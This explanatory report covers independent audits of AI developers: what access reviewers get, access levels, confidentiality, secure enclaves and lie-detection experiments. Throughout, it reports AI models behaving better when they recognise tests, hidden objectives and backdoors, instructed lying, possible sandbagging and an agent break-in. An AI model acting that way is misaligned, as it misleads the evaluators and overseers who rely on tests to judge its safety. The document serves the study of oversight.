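# Outside Review of AI Models' Internals and Safety Procedures, and the Disclosure of What It Finds

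## What outside reviewers examine and why access is disputed

An outside reviewer is a person or organization that examines an AI developer's models, records or safety procedures without being employed by the developer. A government institute may spend a few days testing an unreleased model, for example, or a non-profit may read a company's confidential risk assessment and publish an opinion of it. Developers invite some reviewers. Others open an ordinary account, find a way past a chatbot's safeguards and then have to decide whom to tell.

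Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many facts bearing on safety are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. Companies therefore cannot earn the public's trust just by publishing information or assessing themselves. An independent reviewer has to see the confidential material and report on it. Companies and reviewers disagree about how much the reviewer should see and who should control the report.

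### Weights and activations

A language model converts a message into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and converts the result into a reply. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every message. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular message, so they change when the message does. Weights and activations together make up the model internals.

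A simple hypothetical model either answers or refuses each request. Its early layers reduce each message to two activations. The "danger" activation is 1 if the message is a request for something dangerous and 0 otherwise. The "test" activation is 1 if the message looks like a safety test and 0 if it looks like ordinary use. The last layer multiplies each activation by a learned weight of 1, adds the results and subtracts 1.5, which is also learned. The model refuses if the total is above zero.

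| Message | Danger activation | Test activation | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, looks like a test | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Refusal |
| Dangerous, looks ordinary | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Answer |
| Harmless, looks like a test | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Answer |
| Harmless, looks ordinary | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | Answer |

Suppose a reviewer can only send messages and read replies, and all of the reviewer's dangerous requests look like tests. The model refuses every time, so the reviewer reasonably reports that it is safe. But when a real user makes one of the same requests in an ordinary-looking message, the model answers.

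A reviewer who could see the activations would find the problem. The two harmless messages produce the same output, but their test activations differ, so the model is distinguishing tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The weight of 1 on the test activation means this difference counts towards refusing. From these numbers, the reviewer can work out the dangerous reply without writing a message that passes for ordinary use.

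Real models are much harder to read. They have billions of weights and unlabelled activations, and working out what a given activation tracks is the subject of a research field called interpretability. Reviewers can still benefit from access to internals without fully understanding them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite evidence that red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a system or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the weakness) is more effective with access to activations than with queries alone. They expect deeper access mainly to reduce false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that testing misses. They also expect fewer false alarms when reviewers have the time and background information to rerun a surprising test, which gives companies a reason to want deeper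 reviews too.

Reviewers can answer many questions without access to a model's internals. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to determine whether an application discriminates unlawfully. Judging what a thief could do with a stolen model may require far more access.

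### Safety procedures

A reviewer who looks only at the model can misjudge the danger. Good safeguards can contain a badly behaved model, and a company can do harm with a model it never releases, because its own staff and software use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine the whole organisation. Most of what they would find there falls under four headings.

The safety framework is the company's written policy on dangerous abilities. It sets out which abilities the company will test for, which results should cause concern, and which safeguards those results require. A company might promise, for example, that if a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, it will not release that model without filters that block such help. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, prototyped the idea of tying safeguards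 to measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe their safeguards vaguely, which leaves an outside reviewer with few specific claims to verify.

In a risk report, a developer gives its argument and evidence for how dangerous its models currently are. This differs from the framework, in which the company promises what it will do. Anthropic has written risk reports on the possibility that its models commit sabotage, and METR published a review of the one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

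Monitoring consists of the software and staff that watch models at work and flag misbehaviour. It covers both customers' use and the company's own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision and may have access to sensitive systems.

Finally, reviewers can examine a company's rules for release decisions, including who may approve a launch, on what evidence, and which results would stop it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting on verifying AI development, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 out of concern that it could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues point out that launch dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, which gives outsiders reason to look at how a company reaches these decisions. Meeting records and interviews with staff might reveal that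 pressure, but testing the model will not. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading developer's safety culture.

### Who the reviewers are

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, do much of the official testing. They usually get a model shortly before its release, and sometimes also its written-out reasoning and some internal documents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that its outside assessors had received early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of its o3 model, as well as the final candidates for launch. Reviewers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

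Non-profit evaluators such as METR get much the same access, and a few have negotiated more. Brundage and colleagues listed the deepest arrangements they knew of at the start of 2026 for government and non-profit reviewers. These consisted of testing through an API (a connection that lets outside software send a model inputs and receive its outputs), limited internal documents, the model's reasoning, model versions with the refusals removed, private assurances from the company on specific points, and a single staff interview. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. Even a financially independent reviewer has to stay on good terms with a company to see its next model, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this discourages harsh findings.

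Paid contractors usually get the access their job requires. Some are conventional security auditors, who use long-established methods to check a developer's defences against intruders. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well a system resists jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past its safeguards. The worry is that being paid by the developer could bias their findings. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

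Academics mostly work with the public product. That is enough for many questions, but a company can update the model halfway through an experiment without their seeing the change, which can spoil the earlier results. Uninvited researchers, some of them academics, have the same access as ordinary users and are bound by the same terms of service, which often forbid the probing that finds flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) covers the policies of seven major developers, none of which offered such researchers comprehensive protection.

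In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that went further than the usual arrangements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that their access may include, depending on need, checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Goodfire will analyse model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

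Even this access drew complaints, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the objections of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded reviews exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Their current access goes well beyond use of the API but falls far short of what an employee has.

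### Two confidentiality problems

Companies fear leaks, and the worst would be a leak of the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Smaller leaks can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe how a reviewer who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer the model's size and parts of its design. Someone who reviews several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Details of defences are sensitive because a reviewer's findings about where the filters on dangerous requests fail are, in effect, instructions for an attacker.

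Charnock and colleagues also list the risk of reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public. This is a much weaker reason for secrecy, because the review is partly meant to find such behaviour. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that cites security is protecting its defences or its image.

Reviewers try to earn trust by guarding secrets. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. The policy warns staff against betting in public prediction markets on matters they may have inside information about. It also warns against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a listener can use repeated denials to work out what METR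 does have access to.

Charnock and colleagues think that such precautions, along with technical controls and methods from other industries, can probably keep the risk of leaks manageable. The comparison with other industries is weakest for model weights, because they are files that a thief can copy in full. But most reviews do not require the reviewer to hold a copy of the weights.

Reviewers worry that companies will keep their test questions and train on them. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can store every question. If the questions later end up in training data, the next model may do well on them without having improved in the way the test was meant to measure. For example, it might learn to refuse the two hundred questions about pathogens in a test but still answer a new one. This could happen by accident if the company handles its logs carelessly. Brundage and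 colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. An institute could also hardly send a company tests whose contents are dangerous or secret, and *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions private evaluations with sensitive or even classified contents.

It is hard to address both fears at once because the model and the tests have to be on the same computer. Using the company's machine exposes the reviewer's tests, while using the reviewer's machine exposes the company's weights. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that works on this problem, presented ways to test a model without the company handing over the model or the reviewer handing over the tests.

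### How outside review developed

Software security researchers had faced a similar problem earlier and developed the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes later. Many companies also promised not to sue people who tested in good faith. AI had no comparable customs when, in July 2023, several developers made the voluntary promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming of major new models, covering risks including biological and cyber threats and the models' capacity to copy themselves. They also promised to publish safety evaluations and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. But they agreed to treat unreleased weights, which outside reviewers might want to examine, as core intellectual property and to limit access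 to people whose jobs required it. More than a year later, Stanford HAI judged progress on the bounty promise uneven, as some companies paid for reports of security flaws but few strongly encouraged safety research.

At first, invited reviewers mostly tested models through an API. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for outside tests of early models to the launch of GPT-4. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, outside groups could query a snapshot of the model for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off, according to the Google report quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic, using the company's evidence as well as the model. Reviewers later began working on site. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, with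 access to internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave more direct access to non-public information than in earlier reviews. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both offered to take in outside evaluators. In response, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter setting conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September, with independent audits as a central part. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the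 end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

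## How much access a review needs

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will first have to settle what they may examine. A reviewer who sees too little can approve a dangerous model, but asking for everything gives the company more secrets to protect and may leave the reviewer without time to examine it all. The access needed depends on the question the reviewer is trying to answer, and researchers have only recently started to measure it.

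### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, a reviewer can send a model inputs and see its outputs, but not the computation in between. This can still go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, and to query a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. With these, a reviewer can distinguish a model that has no information about pathogens from one that has a lot but refuses to give it. Nobody can try every message, so finding no problems may only mean that the reviewer did not think of the right one.

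Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the reviewer chooses, as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do.

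With white-box access, a reviewer can examine and compute on the model's weights and activations. The reviewer can also obtain gradients, which show how a small change to each internal number would affect the output. Someone looking for a jailbreak can use gradients to work out which change to a message would weaken the model's refusal most. Reviewers can also alter activations while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes. The company can run the reviewer's code on its own servers or perhaps in a secure enclave (hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner). In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

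Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results, and to the staff who built it. Sometimes a reviewer needs nothing else. For example, checking whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework requires records rather than queries to the model. More often, documents help the reviewer decide where to look. If the training data included a lot of virology, for example, that is a good place to start. But documents cannot always replace deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model and set off by a secret trigger, to be very hard to find through queries, even for a reviewer who has the full training data.

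### Access levels AL1 to AL3

A reviewer who can see every activation but has three days to study them may learn less than one who has only API access but a month to use it. Charnock and colleagues therefore combined model access, information and time into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the reviewer sets, and direct tests of the filters |
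| Information | The company's standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use, broad topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, and the design and performance of safeguards | Adds non-public settings and the methods behind internal tests | Adds detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
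| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in abilities | A release decision that depends on the results |

At AL1, reviewers can find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance. AL2 lets them design tests for the particular model, repeat them until the results are reliable, and attack the safeguards knowing how the filters respond. AL3 should give the most accurate estimate of the worst the model can do, and it lets reviewers compare the company's published results with its full records. The levels follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

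Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. In practice, many reviews have fallen short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. The evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got at most a quarter of the 20 business days set out in AL1.

A company that cannot spare the time might offer another form of access instead. A reviewer who can see the model's word probabilities, for instance, needs fewer samples to get a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can generally replace another, but that judgement was not based on measurements, and later experiments have complicated it.

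### The case against black-box reviews

A 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argues against relying on queries. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, draw on it heavily, citing it for the claims that black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, that access to internals gives reviewers many more methods, and that reviewers without technical information struggle to check what a company reports. These are good reasons to think reviewers could do more with deeper access, but they don't show how much more reviewers would find.

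Researchers can test how much access a review needs with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and investigators try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

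Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could tell whether each team had succeeded, which is rarely possible in a real review. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone does not show whether it needed the weights or could have succeeded with only the training data. It also does not show whether the other team would have succeeded with more time or more queries.

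### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these factors by varying three things together: how much of the model the reviewer can see, how many queries they can make, and how much computing power they have to analyse the results. In place of a human reviewer, they used a probe, a small neural network that takes in the available information and outputs a verdict. They used the probe's number of parameters (learned numbers) to represent computing power.

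Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on cases with known answers and scored it on other cases. They first gave the probe only the model's outputs, then added the raw scores or probabilities behind those outputs, and then added the activations of one layer after another, starting nearest the output. They repeated this with different numbers of queries and probe sizes, running each combination 64 times. If two combinations get the same score, a reviewer can swap one for the other, and Goyal and colleagues call the terms of that swap an exchange rate.

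The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probe estimated each gap from 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs and a reviewer can measure it by collecting enough of them.

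The second task involved a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To pass a fairness review, for example, a company might report an approval for an applicant whom its model rejects. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and created false responses by swapping in the model's response to a similar input, for which it gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

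With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. On average, the raw output score added 0.08 and the last layer's activations added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the input the developer actually used. In a variant, the researchers did not match the confidence of the false responses. The false responses then came from inputs the model was unsure about, and the raw output score alone caught nearly all of them. A reviewer may therefore need deeper access to catch a developer who cheats carefully than one who cheats carelessly.

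For the third task, lie detection, they used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, after being told to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

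With 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe, the average AUROC was 0.86 from the text alone and 0.90 with a summary of the word probabilities. Activations from one layer near the output raised it to 0.98, and five more layers raised it only to 0.99. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

The results for individual models give some measurements of how much one kind of access can substitute for another. The table compares a probe that used one layer's activations and 100 transcripts with one that used word probabilities but no activations.

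| Model | AUROC with one layer and 100 transcripts | Transcripts needed to match it without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | About 1,000 (0.856) |
| Gemma | 0.930 | About 3,000 (0.932) |
| Llama | 0.936 | More than 3,000 (0.915 at 3,000) |
| Qwen | 0.983 | More than 3,000 (0.884 at 3,000) |

If Mistral's developer refused to share activations, a reviewer could accept ten times as many transcripts instead and lose nothing on this task. The same trade would be bad for a reviewer of Qwen. Nobody will know in advance how many transcripts would make up for missing activations in a new model, which limits how far either side can rely on such a figure in a negotiation.

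These scores are also for the kind of lie the researchers had trained the probes on. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three other kinds, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the first kind, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model picks a wrong answer to such a question. In the third, it misdescribes its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish.

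The wrong answers to dangerous questions were the hardest to detect. With full access, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Without activations, they had scored slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56. The probes given activations also tended to get worse at detecting new kinds of lie when they were trained on more transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. That would explain why Llama's probe did best, at 0.81, on the lies about character, some of which also followed an instruction to lie.

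A reviewer is often looking for a kind of deception that nobody has yet collected examples of. A detector that scored 0.99 in development may be nearly useless at finding it.

The results are a rough guide to what a reviewer should ask for. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues did not test gradients, fine-tuning or company records. Reviewers with better methods might also learn more from the same access. The finding that more computing power helped only a little concerns the size of a probe. A reviewer who wants to run thousands of automated attacks may still need a lot of computing power.

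### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see activations because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. Apollo Research found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour when, in a joint project with OpenAI, it edited the o3 model's chain of thought. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who relied only on the original behaviour would have underestimated the model's tendency to misbehave covertly.

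A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found signs of unspoken awareness in the activations 6.5% of the time, while the model put its awareness into words only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed activations related to recognising tests in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Outside evaluators cannot repeat these experiments by sending queries. Apollo wants companies to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what internal evaluators have, unless a company can show that they do not need it.

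The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues found only partly weaken this case. In their lie-detection task, the first layer of activations was the most valuable addition, and activations are what Apollo is asking for. Differences in terminology obscure some of this agreement, since Apollo speaks of white-box access where Charnock and colleagues would call a limited view of activations grey-box. The results do suggest that a reviewer doesn't always need every layer. But Goyal and colleagues only read activations, whereas Anthropic altered them to suppress its models' awareness of tests.

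Apollo's evidence has gaps too. The o3 experiment required editing the written reasoning, which a company could permit without revealing any activations. The 6.5% figure depends on a detector, and there is no ground truth for what a model has noticed but not written. The lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies, so a reviewer should be cautious about this figure. Suppressing the awareness and checking whether the model behaves differently is more convincing, because reviewers can observe behaviour directly. Reviewers looking for deception have good reason to ask to read and alter activations, but they should not treat a reading that shows no deception as proof of honesty.

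### Matching access to the question

Suppose a company sells a language model to banks and the public, and a reviewer wants to answer three questions about the model with as little access as possible.

Black-box access is enough to test whether a bank's model approves loans for one group less often than for another with the same finances, but the reviewer needs many queries. If the model approves about half of all applications, comparing *n* applications per group gives a standard error of √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*). With 100 per group, that is about 7 percentage points, so the reviewer could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. With 2,500 per group, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the same gap is easy to detect. The reviewer should ask for a high query limit and the instructions that the bank gives the model, since access to the model's activations would add little.

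To test whether a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, a reviewer needs the helpful-only version with the filters off, because a refusal from the public product only shows that the safeguards worked on that message. This is still black-box access and part of AL1. If customers can fine-tune the model, or if the worry is that someone will steal the weights, the reviewer should also be able to fine-tune it, which requires one item from AL2. A dangerous answer would then be strong evidence of danger, but a poor answer would be weaker evidence of safety because the model might be underperforming on purpose.

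To check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, a reviewer can start by removing mentions of tests from its chain of thought, as Apollo Research did with o3. If the chain of thought never mentions tests, someone has to suppress the relevant activations instead. The company could do this itself and give the reviewer API access to the altered model through what Apollo calls a steerable endpoint. The reviewer would not have to see the activations but would have to trust that the company had suppressed the right ones. A reviewer who lacks that trust needs to read and change the activations directly, which is the part of AL3 relevant to this question.

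### Testing a different model from the one in use

Even a reviewer with the right kind of access may be testing the wrong model. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may change a model significantly in the 20 business days before its release, so customers get a different version from the one reviewers tested. Further training can add abilities or remove restraints, and a new filter can change the answers even if the weights stay the same. Sometimes the reviewer cannot test the relevant model at all. Goyal and colleagues say that METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in when it investigated the incident.

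Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led to complaints that the company had made outside testing unreliable. When Fable's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Users would not see Anthropic's intervention when they asked about developing advanced language models. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt, steering its activations or lightly fine-tuning it, according to the passage from Fable's documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

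*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure offers evaluators little reassurance because it is a share of all requests, and a test of how well Fable does AI research might consist almost entirely of requests that the limits targeted. A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

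Hidden limits may have hindered attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that attackers can use a visible refusal to learn whether an attempt has worked and improve the next one. But users cannot report a false alarm that they cannot see. A hidden limit is also worse than a refusal for an evaluator, who can count refusals but will unknowingly record a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best effort.

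The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble several evaluators had, which came mainly from the visible safeguards. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable before its release, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index in Fable's place. It counted those answers in Fable's score, so Fable's first place partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted refusals as failures. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On graduate-level science questions, however, Fable fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place.

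ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize did not want to expose its private questions.

The complaint is therefore justified for the subjects the filters covered, but much weaker for general scores. None of these figures isolates the effect of the hidden limits, which Anthropic withdrew within about two days. An outside evaluator would have struggled to detect those limits without an unrestricted copy of Fable for comparison. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July because of US export controls, so users could not run further tests during that time.

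A score for Fable without its filters would describe a model the public could not use. A score with the filters on could go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusted them. Both scores are useful if the evaluator labels them clearly. Vals AI publishes two sets of scores, which is a good approach. A review should also give the version, the date and the share of requests the model refused.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

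A developer's own staff may face none of these limits. The mid-2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* argues that closing the gap in access between insiders and outside safety researchers should be a priority for the coming year. It lists five causes, in descending order of expected severity. Companies may never release their best models, or may release them months after their own staff start using them. They may add safeguards that do not apply to staff, or set prices and usage limits that outsiders cannot work with. They may also keep to themselves the techniques that get the most out of a model, such as fine-tuning.

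A fixed delay in outsiders' access to models would matter more as AI progress accelerates. The essay uses a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 84 times faster by February 2029. Outsiders would work 9 times faster with a three-month-old model and 3.3 times faster with a six-month-old one. The essay warns that this probably exaggerates the gap, because AI would speed up much of outsiders' work less than software research.

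This is mainly an argument about using models to do safety research. One commenter distinguished that from studying the models themselves, which depends more on access to fine-tuning and model internals. Safeguards can hinder both. The author did not expect them to add much to the gap, but several researchers replied that filters were already blocking their work. A METR employee commented that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

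Some evaluators get more access than others. According to the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, Apollo had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research, while METR had stated publicly that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Commenters disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose such arrangements. Keeping them private spares companies further requests, which may make them more willing to grant access. But readers cannot judge a review properly without knowing what the reviewer could test.

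The author put the chance that Mythos-class models would be the last that almost anyone could buy at perhaps 10%. Another commenter doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. Commercial needs may also narrow the gap. As companies hire more people and trust each of them less, they will want fine-tuning tools and other interfaces that are safe even if an employee is hostile. Once they have built these for their own staff, offering them to outside reviewers should cost less.

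## Letting reviewers test a model without handing it over

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, a language model it was developing, and someone published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the leak as an example of accidental exposure. Companies guard their best models more closely. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a readable copy of a leading model's weights to keep the evaluator's test questions secret.

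There are five main ways to give a reviewer access without a copy, and they differ mostly in who has to trust whom.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can do | What could leak | Who has to trust whom | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on company premises | Use internal systems, read documents, question staff | Anything the reviewer sees, and any tests run on company machines | The company trusts the reviewer's discretion, and the reviewer trusts the company not to keep the tests | Weeks on site, plus vetting |
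| Company staff run the reviewer's code | Any analysis the reviewer can write in advance | The reviewer's tests and methods | The reviewer trusts the company to run the code unaltered on the right model | A round of checking for every change |
| Interface that returns selected activations | Read, and perhaps alter, chosen parts of the computation | Details of the model's design, and the reviewer's prompts | The reviewer trusts the company to return genuine values | Slow to build, quick to use |
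| Secure enclave | Run any code that both sides have approved | Whatever the approved code lets out | Both trust the chipmaker not to collude with the cloud provider | Legal agreements and code review, then a fairly quick run |
| Open-weight model as a stand-in | Anything | None of the company's secrets | Nobody, but the reviewer assumes the two models are alike | Can start at once |

Reviewers have to work on company premises to see safety procedures in operation, such as whether an alert from the monitoring software reaches someone who acts on it. On-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. In AI, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to the developer's live internal systems, so it can be hard to tell whether internal safeguards are good enough. The drawback of on-site work is that reviewers may learn trade secrets,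 which they will still know after they leave.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has demonstrated how a developer's staff can run a reviewer's code, using the risk of biological misuse as an example. The reviewer writes and tests the code on mock data, which is invented data in the same format as the real data. The developer reads the code, asks for changes if necessary, runs it on the private data and returns the results. Reading the code lets the developer catch a program that would output private data disguised as a result. But it also shows the developer exactly what the reviewer is looking for, and the reviewer has no proof that the results are real.

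The main choice in designing an interface for activations is how much it returns. Suppose a model has 60 layers and computes 10,000 activations in each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). A 1,000-token reply then involves 600 million activations. A lie detector reduces them to one score, so the company could run the reviewer's detector alongside the model and send back only the score. This would reveal very little about the model's design. But the reviewer could not explore the activations for something unexpected, which is often the reason for asking to see them.

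*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind inside an enclave, with a checkpoint that limits how much information leaves. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

An open-weight model is most useful for practice, because a reviewer can develop a detector on it, find the bugs and arrive at the company with working code. The results may not carry over to the company's secret model. The open models that Goyal and colleagues tested differed a lot in how much their activations helped detect lying, and a secret model could differ more.

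### How a secure enclave protects both sides

An enclave hides data even from the owner of the computer it runs on. This protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud provider that inspected the memory would find only encrypted data. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference (running a model inside an enclave) adds that even the operating system cannot read the memory, and that the hardware disables debugging tools that could otherwise monitor a program.

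Encryption hides the data from the cloud provider, but two parties sharing an enclave also need to know what its software will do with their data. Attestation proves to them which code is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes. Each party compares the list with the hashes it expects and sends its data only if they all match. Each request for the signed list includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

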